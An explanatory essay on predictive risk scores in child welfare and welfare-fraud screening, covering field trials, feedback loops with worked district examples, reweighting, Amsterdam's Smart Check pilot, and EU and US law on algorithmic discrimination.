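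*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports another randomised trial, of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities. Unlike the Colorado teams, these supervisors acted more strongly on high scores, so the effect of a score seems to depend on how an agency uses it.

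### What caseworkers do when they disagree with a score

In Douglas, another Colorado county, scores had little apparent effect on caseworkers' decisions. Wildeman and three co-authors studied transcripts of 41 recorded meetings at which caseworkers discussed 207 reports. Some of the teams had access to a score from 1 to 20. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision, and no significant association between scores and decisions overall.

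Caseworkers welcomed scores that matched their own judgment and ignored those in the middle. One said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." When a score contradicted their decision, they usually looked for a reason the tool was wrong. In one of the two exceptions, a team had planned to dismiss an allegation of physical abuse but changed its mind after a score of 16 prompted a member to point out that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts.

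One dismissed report of possible physical neglect had a score of 19. A caseworker argued that the child was not malnourished for lack of food, had soap to wash with, even if only in small pieces, and had eventually got home from school. The caseworker was distinguishing poverty from neglect, a distinction that can't be recorded in a single "neglect" column. Dismissing the report may have spared a poor family an investigation or left a neglected child without help. The transcripts don't include what happened afterwards.

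Some of the caseworkers' corrections were based on a mistake about the model. They expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but this model did not use criminal records. If they discounted a high score because of an old conviction, they were correcting for an effect the conviction did not have. Better training could fix this more easily than changing the model.

The timing of the scores may help explain why they mattered more in Larimer than in Douglas. In Larimer, the team heard the allegation, saw the score, and then discussed the family. In Douglas, the team discussed the family and reached a view before looking at the score. People who have already made up their minds have a reason to explain a score away. The counties also differed in other ways, and the Douglas recordings were made soon after the tool was introduced, when staff were still getting used to it.

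### How decisions can keep a false record alive

When scores change decisions, they also change the records used to train later models. This is called a feedback loop. In Northampton, for example, the score led to more foster-care placements among the children it ranked highest. If the agency later trained a model to predict placements, those extra placements would make similar families look riskier.

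Each of the two invented districts has 400 households with serious neglect out of 10,000, but officials have recorded 296 cases in the poorer district and 100 in the richer one. Suppose the agency can make 1,000 visits a year and divides them in proportion to recorded cases. It makes about 747 visits in the poorer district and 253 in the richer one. Visitors find neglect in 4 per cent of the households they visit in each district, which gives about 30 new cases in the poorer district and 10 in the richer one. If the agency uses these new cases to plan next year's visits, it will divide the visits in the same way. The model will also seem accurate, because it predicted three times as many cases in the poorer district and visitors found three times as many.

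In symbols, let q be the poorer district's share of visits, and let a and b be the shares of visits that produce a recorded case in the poorer and richer districts. The ratio of new cases is then

aq / b(1 − q).

The ratio of visits between the districts is therefore multiplied by a/b each year. If a and b are equal, the split stays the same, whether it began at three to one or one to one, so the records contain no information about which split is right.

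If a and b differ even slightly, the split keeps moving in one direction. Suppose visitors also mistake poverty for neglect in 1 per cent of the poorer district's households without neglect, as officials did in the original records. Then a is 4.96 per cent and b is 4 per cent, so the ratio grows by a factor of 1.24 each year, rising from about 3 to nearly 9 after five years. The table compares this with other ways of planning visits. In every row except the third, the first year's visits follow the old records.

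| How the agency divides later visits | What visitors record | Poorer district's share in year 1 | Share in year 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By last year's cases | True cases | 75% | 75% |
| By last year's cases | True cases and mistakes | 75% | 90% |
| All to the district with more cases | True cases | 100% | 100% |
| By last year's cases per visit | True cases | 75% | 50% |
| By last year's cases per visit | True cases and mistakes | 75% | 55% |

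In the third row, the richer district disappears from the new data because nobody visits its 400 neglected households. The agency would not find out even if neglect there doubled.

A loop can come to favour the district that starts with fewer records. If neglect were more common in the richer district, at 5 per cent compared with 4, proportional visits would multiply the poorer district's three-to-one lead by 0.8 each year, erasing it after five years. Visits would then pile up in the richer district. The loop exaggerates any difference in what visitors find, whether it comes from actual neglect or from their mistakes.

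With only about 40 new cases a year, chance would also shift an even split between equal districts, typically by about 8 percentage points in the first year. Nothing would correct the shift, because the next year's visits would follow the new split.

### A correction, and what it leaves uncorrected

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and Neville, 2017) uses a mathematical model to prove why such loops occur when police patrols follow predictions based on the crimes that earlier patrols found. It also shows how to change the system's input data so that it learns the true crime rates. A police force could use this method without knowing how a vendor's prediction software works internally.

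In the example of the two districts, an agency can get the same benefit by dividing cases by visits. Thirty cases from 747 visits and 10 from 253 both give a rate of 4 per cent, so the agency would split the next year's visits evenly. This works only if every district gets enough visits for a reliable estimate. An agency that sends everyone to one district can't calculate a rate for the other. The agency also has to record why each visit took place, so that it can separate the visits it chose from cases that came to light in other ways.

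Dividing by visits stops the error from growing, but it does not remove the label bias. In the last row of the table, the poorer district still receives 55 per cent of the visits because visitors there continue to wrongly record some poor families as neglectful.

Many records come from the public, not from patrols or visits, and these can weaken a loop. Ensign and colleagues found that reported crimes reduce the runaway effect but can't remove it completely. Suppose neglect occurs in 5 per cent of households in the poorer district and 4 per cent in the richer one. Visits split in proportion to need would give the poorer district 56 per cent. If the only records came from visits, its share would climb towards 100 per cent. If residents also report 25 cases a year in the poorer district and 20 in the richer one, its share settles at about 61 per cent. This is much closer to 56 per cent, but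 only because residents of both districts report equally reliably. If they report poor families too readily, their calls will add to the distortion.

### Simulated loops and real ones

The best-known policing example is Kristian Lum and William Isaac's simulation for Oakland, California. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) cites their work as showing that PredPol, a popular commercial model, would mark predominantly Black neighbourhoods as crime hotspots. If police then made more arrests there and added them to the training data, the next predictions would point to the same places. A simulation can show that a model would behave this way under stated assumptions, but we need field evidence to know how closely a real police force follows the predictions and how many of its new records come from the resulting patrols.

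Child-welfare agencies provide some field evidence about the first step of a feedback loop, the effect of scores on decisions. In Allegheny, the racial gap among the highest-scoring reports narrowed and stayed narrower until the data ended in 2019, whereas a runaway loop would have widened it. *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) covers 121 counties in eight states. After counties adopted risk scores for investigations, the share of investigated children with confirmed maltreatment fell by about 1 per cent, with the decline concentrated among lower-risk, Black and Hispanic children. These results are evidence against the idea that scores always expose minority families to more intervention. They are weaker evidence about the later steps, because a loop may take several rounds of retraining to appear.

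The danger also depends on the label, the outcome the model learns to predict. The second version of Allegheny's model learned only from reports that staff had investigated, so it estimated how often an investigation led to a child's removal. Investigating more families of one kind would not by itself raise their scores through the label, but it could raise them through the inputs, because the model counts a family's past contact with the agency. When staff investigate a family because of its high score, the investigation can lengthen the family's record and so raise its score the next time someone reports it.

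New York is a good place to look for a feedback loop because the data for its retrained severe-harm model include investigations opened after the agency began using the score. The agency could train one version of the model only on outcomes from before the score existed and another on later outcomes, then score the same families with both. If the later version ranked closely watched neighbourhoods higher, the agency could check a random sample of families to find out whether danger had increased in those neighbourhoods or whether there were only more records.

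## Repairing the model, changing its use or dropping it

Suppose random checks in New York found that the closely watched neighbourhoods had more records but no more danger. Retraining the model on newer cases would then repeat the error. The agency would have to change the records, change how staff use the score, or drop the score. The right choice depends on the fault, and some popular repairs correct a fault that the model may not have.

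### Correcting the label or the sample

A better label fixes a model that predicts the wrong thing. The hospital model that ranked patients by cost lost most of its bias once the label included health. That worked because hospitals record diagnoses as well as bills. A child-welfare agency has no record of neglect more accurate than its case files, and rereading them would remove mistaken cases but not add the ones the agency missed.

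Random checks correct for selective labels because they show what happens among people whom nobody suspected. An agency can add them to its existing checks. Suppose a welfare office receives 2,000 applications. It investigates all 100 that prompted a tip and a random one in 20 of the other 1,900, which makes 95. Investigators find errors in 40 of the tip cases and 4 of the random ones. In the raw data, 44 of 195 applications have errors, or 23 per cent. But each random case stands for 20 applications, so the office should count 40 + 4 × 20 = 120 errors in 2,000 applications, or 6 per cent. If each random case also counts 20 times in training, the model learns from data that roughly represent all the applications.

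But the estimate depends heavily on a few cases. With two errors in the random group instead of four, it would be 4 per cent, and with six it would be 8. Most random checks also fall on people who have done nothing wrong. In Amsterdam, an advisory council estimated that around 3 per cent of welfare applications were fraudulent. At that rate, 3,400 random investigations would find about 100 cases of fraud, and the other 3,300 or so would be of honest applicants. And if investigators judge some groups more harshly, they will do so in the random cases too.

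### Reweighting the records

Reweighting changes how much each record counts in training without changing the record itself. Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders described the method in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (2012). For each combination of group and label, the builder works out how many records there would be if the label had nothing to do with group membership, then divides that by the actual number to get the weight for those records.

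In the two invented districts, officials recorded neglect in 396 of 20,000 households, or 1.98 per cent. If the recorded rate were the same in both districts, each would have 198 cases.

| | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Richer district, recorded case | 100 | 198 | 1.98 |
| Poorer district, recorded case | 296 | 198 | 0.67 |
| Richer district, no record | 9,900 | 9,802 | 0.99 |
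| Poorer district, no record | 9,704 | 9,802 | 1.01 |

Both weighted rates are now 1.98 per cent. Serious neglect occurs in 4 per cent of households in each district, so a model that uses only the district would correctly rank the two equally, but both scores would be about half what they should be.

But the weights would be the same whatever the true rates were. The earlier calculation showed that the records also fit true rates of 2 per cent in the richer district and 5.9 per cent in the poorer one. If those rates were correct, the original records would rank the districts correctly, and reweighting would hide a nearly threefold difference in danger to children. Reweighting is right only if the true rates are equal, and a builder has to establish that from another source.

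Reweighting also doesn't correct any individual record. The 96 poorer households that officials wrongly recorded as neglectful keep that label, and they make up 64 of the district's 198 weighted cases. If officials made those mistakes because they saw empty fridges, a model with data on empty fridges will still learn to treat an empty fridge as a sign of neglect. The 500 households whose neglect nobody recorded still count as free of it.

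### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried reweighting on Smart Check, a model that flagged welfare applications for investigation. The city gave journalists the code and several versions of the model, and ran their tests on its own data. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the technical analysis, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story of the people involved.

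Caseworkers in Amsterdam review each application and pass doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworkers' first review. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems with a larger share of those it investigated, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

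The model used 15 inputs, including past benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. Its builders left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how each input affects the score. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public Algorithm Register entry on the system, one employee then checked the flag, a second investigated and a third made the final decision.

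Smart Check's labels came from about 3,400 past investigations. Over half were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas the caseworkers' process flagged only about 7 per cent of the people it covered. The city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. So Smart Check had selective labels, and possibly label bias, before anyone tested it for fairness.

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The results depended on the definition of fairness, as these figures for the original model show.

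| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and on Dutch applicants by the last. The figures imply that 60 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 47 per cent of Dutch applicants had the label "investigation worthy". Because these rates differed, the measures were bound to conflict, as they did over COMPAS.

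The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14 per cent more likely than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

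The team then reweighted the training data by nationality, much as in the table of districts. Applications worth investigating counted for more if the applicant had a Western nationality and for less if not. Other applications counted for less if the applicant had a Western nationality and for more if not. This nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, the model also appeared to be 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

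However, Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting had widened other gaps. The share of flags that were wrong differed much more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants than before. The original model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and reweighting made this worse. The city hadn't looked at parents in its bias analysis.

In mid-2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. (The register dates the pilot to April to July, and Lighthouse Reports to June to August.) The model now wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch ones. It led to more investigations instead of fewer, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one. This last comparison is a little uncertain. Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing the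 same applications, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening. If so, the model could be compared only with their earlier work.

The extra investigations are fairly easy to explain. A model trained on data where half the cases are positive will score ordinary applicants too high, and the city could have raised the threshold to compensate. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The team may have chosen weights to suit people the city had already investigated, but the pilot scored everyone who applied, and a correction that is right for one population can be too strong for the other.

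Chance may also have contributed. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. It would have wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often, but a gap at least that large would occur about 15 per cent of the time if the model treated men and women alike. The same relative gap would be less likely to arise by chance if the model wrongly flagged a larger share of both groups. A city planning such a pilot should work out beforehand how many applications it needs to detect the gaps it cares about.

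Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 and later said it would have been very hard to justify continuing after finding so much bias. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024. The register entry, last edited in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still includes the claims that the model treats groups more equally and picks out applications better than staff do. Readers who rely on such registers need to know whether the claims date from before or after real use.

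Stopping Smart Check was reasonable, since the model had failed at both of its purposes. But Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whose bias it had measured but not corrected. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 letter to the city council, describes a plan to run random checks alongside those prompted by suspicion, to see whether bias plays a part. Random checks before the project began would also have given Smart Check better training data.

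### Separate thresholds for different groups

A builder who knows how far off the scores are for a group can correct for it with a separate threshold. In the earlier example, poorer children who score 18 have serious injuries only as often as richer children who score 15, so an agency that investigates richer families from a score of 15 should investigate poorer ones from 18. This requires no retraining, and it corrects a measured error, whereas reweighting assumes one. The correction is still crude, because it gives the same allowance to a poor family that officials had hardly ever watched as to one they had watched for years. Without outside evidence, separate thresholds can do the kind of harm described in the diabetes example.

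They may also be illegal. A Dutch guide, *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026), explains that an algorithm discriminates directly if a variable, category or selection tool explicitly refers to a protected group, and that this is forbidden unless the law makes an exception. Setting a different threshold for each nationality would seem to fit this definition. Amsterdam used nationality only to weight the training data, so the finished model did not need an applicant's nationality as an input.

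### Offering help, or not scoring at all

Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised Amsterdam and opposed Smart Check, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. Using a score to offer help makes a wrong flag less harmful, though the score is no more accurate. Suppose the invented agency offers rent support that the family can refuse, and a needless offer does a quarter as much harm as a needless visit, as it might. The threshold then falls from 1/13 (about 8 per cent) to 1/49 (about 2 per cent), and many more families get an offer.

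A biased score will still misdirect the help. If the agency used the original records of the two districts and a threshold of 2 per cent, only families in the poorer district would get the offer, though neglect is equally common in both. Poor families may benefit from that mistake, but neglected children in the other district would be missed. When a score understates poor people's needs, as the hospital's cost score did, using it to hand out help gives them less than they should get. Families must also be able to refuse the offer safely. If staff note a refusal in a child-welfare file and the model counts it as a sign of risk, refusing help will raise the family's score.

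An agency that drops the score still has to decide whom to check. Until 2007, Amsterdam visited every welfare applicant at home, which treated everyone alike but was far more intrusive than visiting only some of them. Choosing people at random is also even-handed, though it finds fewer problems per visit. The agency can also check fewer people and impose lighter penalties. In the 2024 letter, Gemeente Amsterdam promises lower fines and says it will not treat people who make a small mistake as fraudsters. These changes would reduce the harm of a wrong suspicion, whether it came from a person or a model.

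### The dispute over repair

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue for repair in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). People who discriminate may hide their reasons or not know them, so a court usually has to infer discrimination from a pattern of decisions. With a model, an investigator can examine the label, the inputs and the training data, change one of them, and run the model again. Kleinberg and his co-authors say this works only if rules require builders to keep those records and let others inspect them.

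Amsterdam's executive took a similar view in October 2023, weeks before the pilot ended. Its *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023) called a ban on algorithms undesirable and argued that bias is at least as hard to detect in human decisions. The city's own experience partly supports this. The team could measure the model's bias and alter it, but the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on bias among its staff. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that going back to caseworkers also meant choosing a biased process. But Smart Check also shows that a bias can be hard to remove even when it is easy to measure.

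Opponents of these systems object to what they are used for, not only to their errors. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks calls them a "digital poorhouse", through which governments watch and manage people who depend on public services. She proposes asking whether anyone would tolerate a tool if it were aimed at people who are not poor. A welfare-fraud model could have equal error rates for every race and nationality and still fail that test. Dorothy Roberts argues that child-protection agencies investigate and separate families whose main problem is poverty. If she is right, repairing the score would make the same harmful system look more objective. The ACLU criticises child-welfare agencies for punishing poverty as well as for the design of their models.

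Some of the people who would have been scored by Smart Check agreed. Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and advocates. The council's comments led the city to cut the number of inputs and leave out age, but in March 2022 the council asked the city to stop the project, calling the model disproportionate when so few applications were fraudulent. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, thought the caseworkers' process was discriminatory too. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal instead with the rising cost of living, the paperwork and the distrust.

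The two sides are partly answering different questions. If an agency will investigate 1,000 families regardless, a more accurate list will spare some innocent ones, and Kleinberg and his co-authors are right to want it. But Eubanks and Roberts have the better argument if a repaired score helps an agency keep up investigations it would otherwise have cut. The trial in Larimer County supports repair, because children did better when staff saw a score, and staff did not investigate more families as a result. But the trial had no group of families who got money or housing instead of an investigation, which is the comparison opponents would want.

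In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (2023), the advisory committee of the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit accepts risk profiling to choose welfare recipients for reinvestigation, but only under strict conditions. The committee treats the purpose of the reinvestigation as a leading factor in judging which criteria a model may use. This is sensible, because an input that helps find people who have been underpaid may be unacceptable in a search for fraud.

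### What the law allows and requires

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties, short of a ban, on "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Essential Services*, these include a system that flags benefit applications for investigation, even if a caseworker then takes over. Credit scoring is also high-risk. A score used to help people can still be high-risk, for example if it ranks them for social housing or limited home care. A system that uses anonymised data to suggest suitable support services falls outside the category for public benefits.

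The EU's AI Act requires builders of high-risk systems to look for and correct biases that could violate fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Public bodies must also assess such a system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 27*). An amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*), and they will now apply to systems of this kind from 2 December 2027 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026). The Act's ban on social scoring has applied since February 2025 (European Commission, *AI Act*).

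The amending law also makes testing easier. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* lets builders of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. In the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers explain why they extended this permission to the agencies that use such systems and to other kinds of AI. Income is not in the sensitive category, so an agency can compare error rates for richer and poorer people without this permission, though ordinary privacy law still applies.

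Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be illegal because it harms a protected group without good reason, even if nobody intended the harm. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules (Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*). In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its regulations for the bodies it funds. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Civil Rights Act. The Supreme Court recognised similar claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015.

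People who use public services have less protection. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers federally funded programmes, so enforcement depends on the federal agencies that the order told to hold back. Poverty is also not generally a protected trait in federal civil-rights law. A family scored unfairly because it is poor would usually have to show discrimination on some other ground, such as race or disability, or find a remedy in state law.
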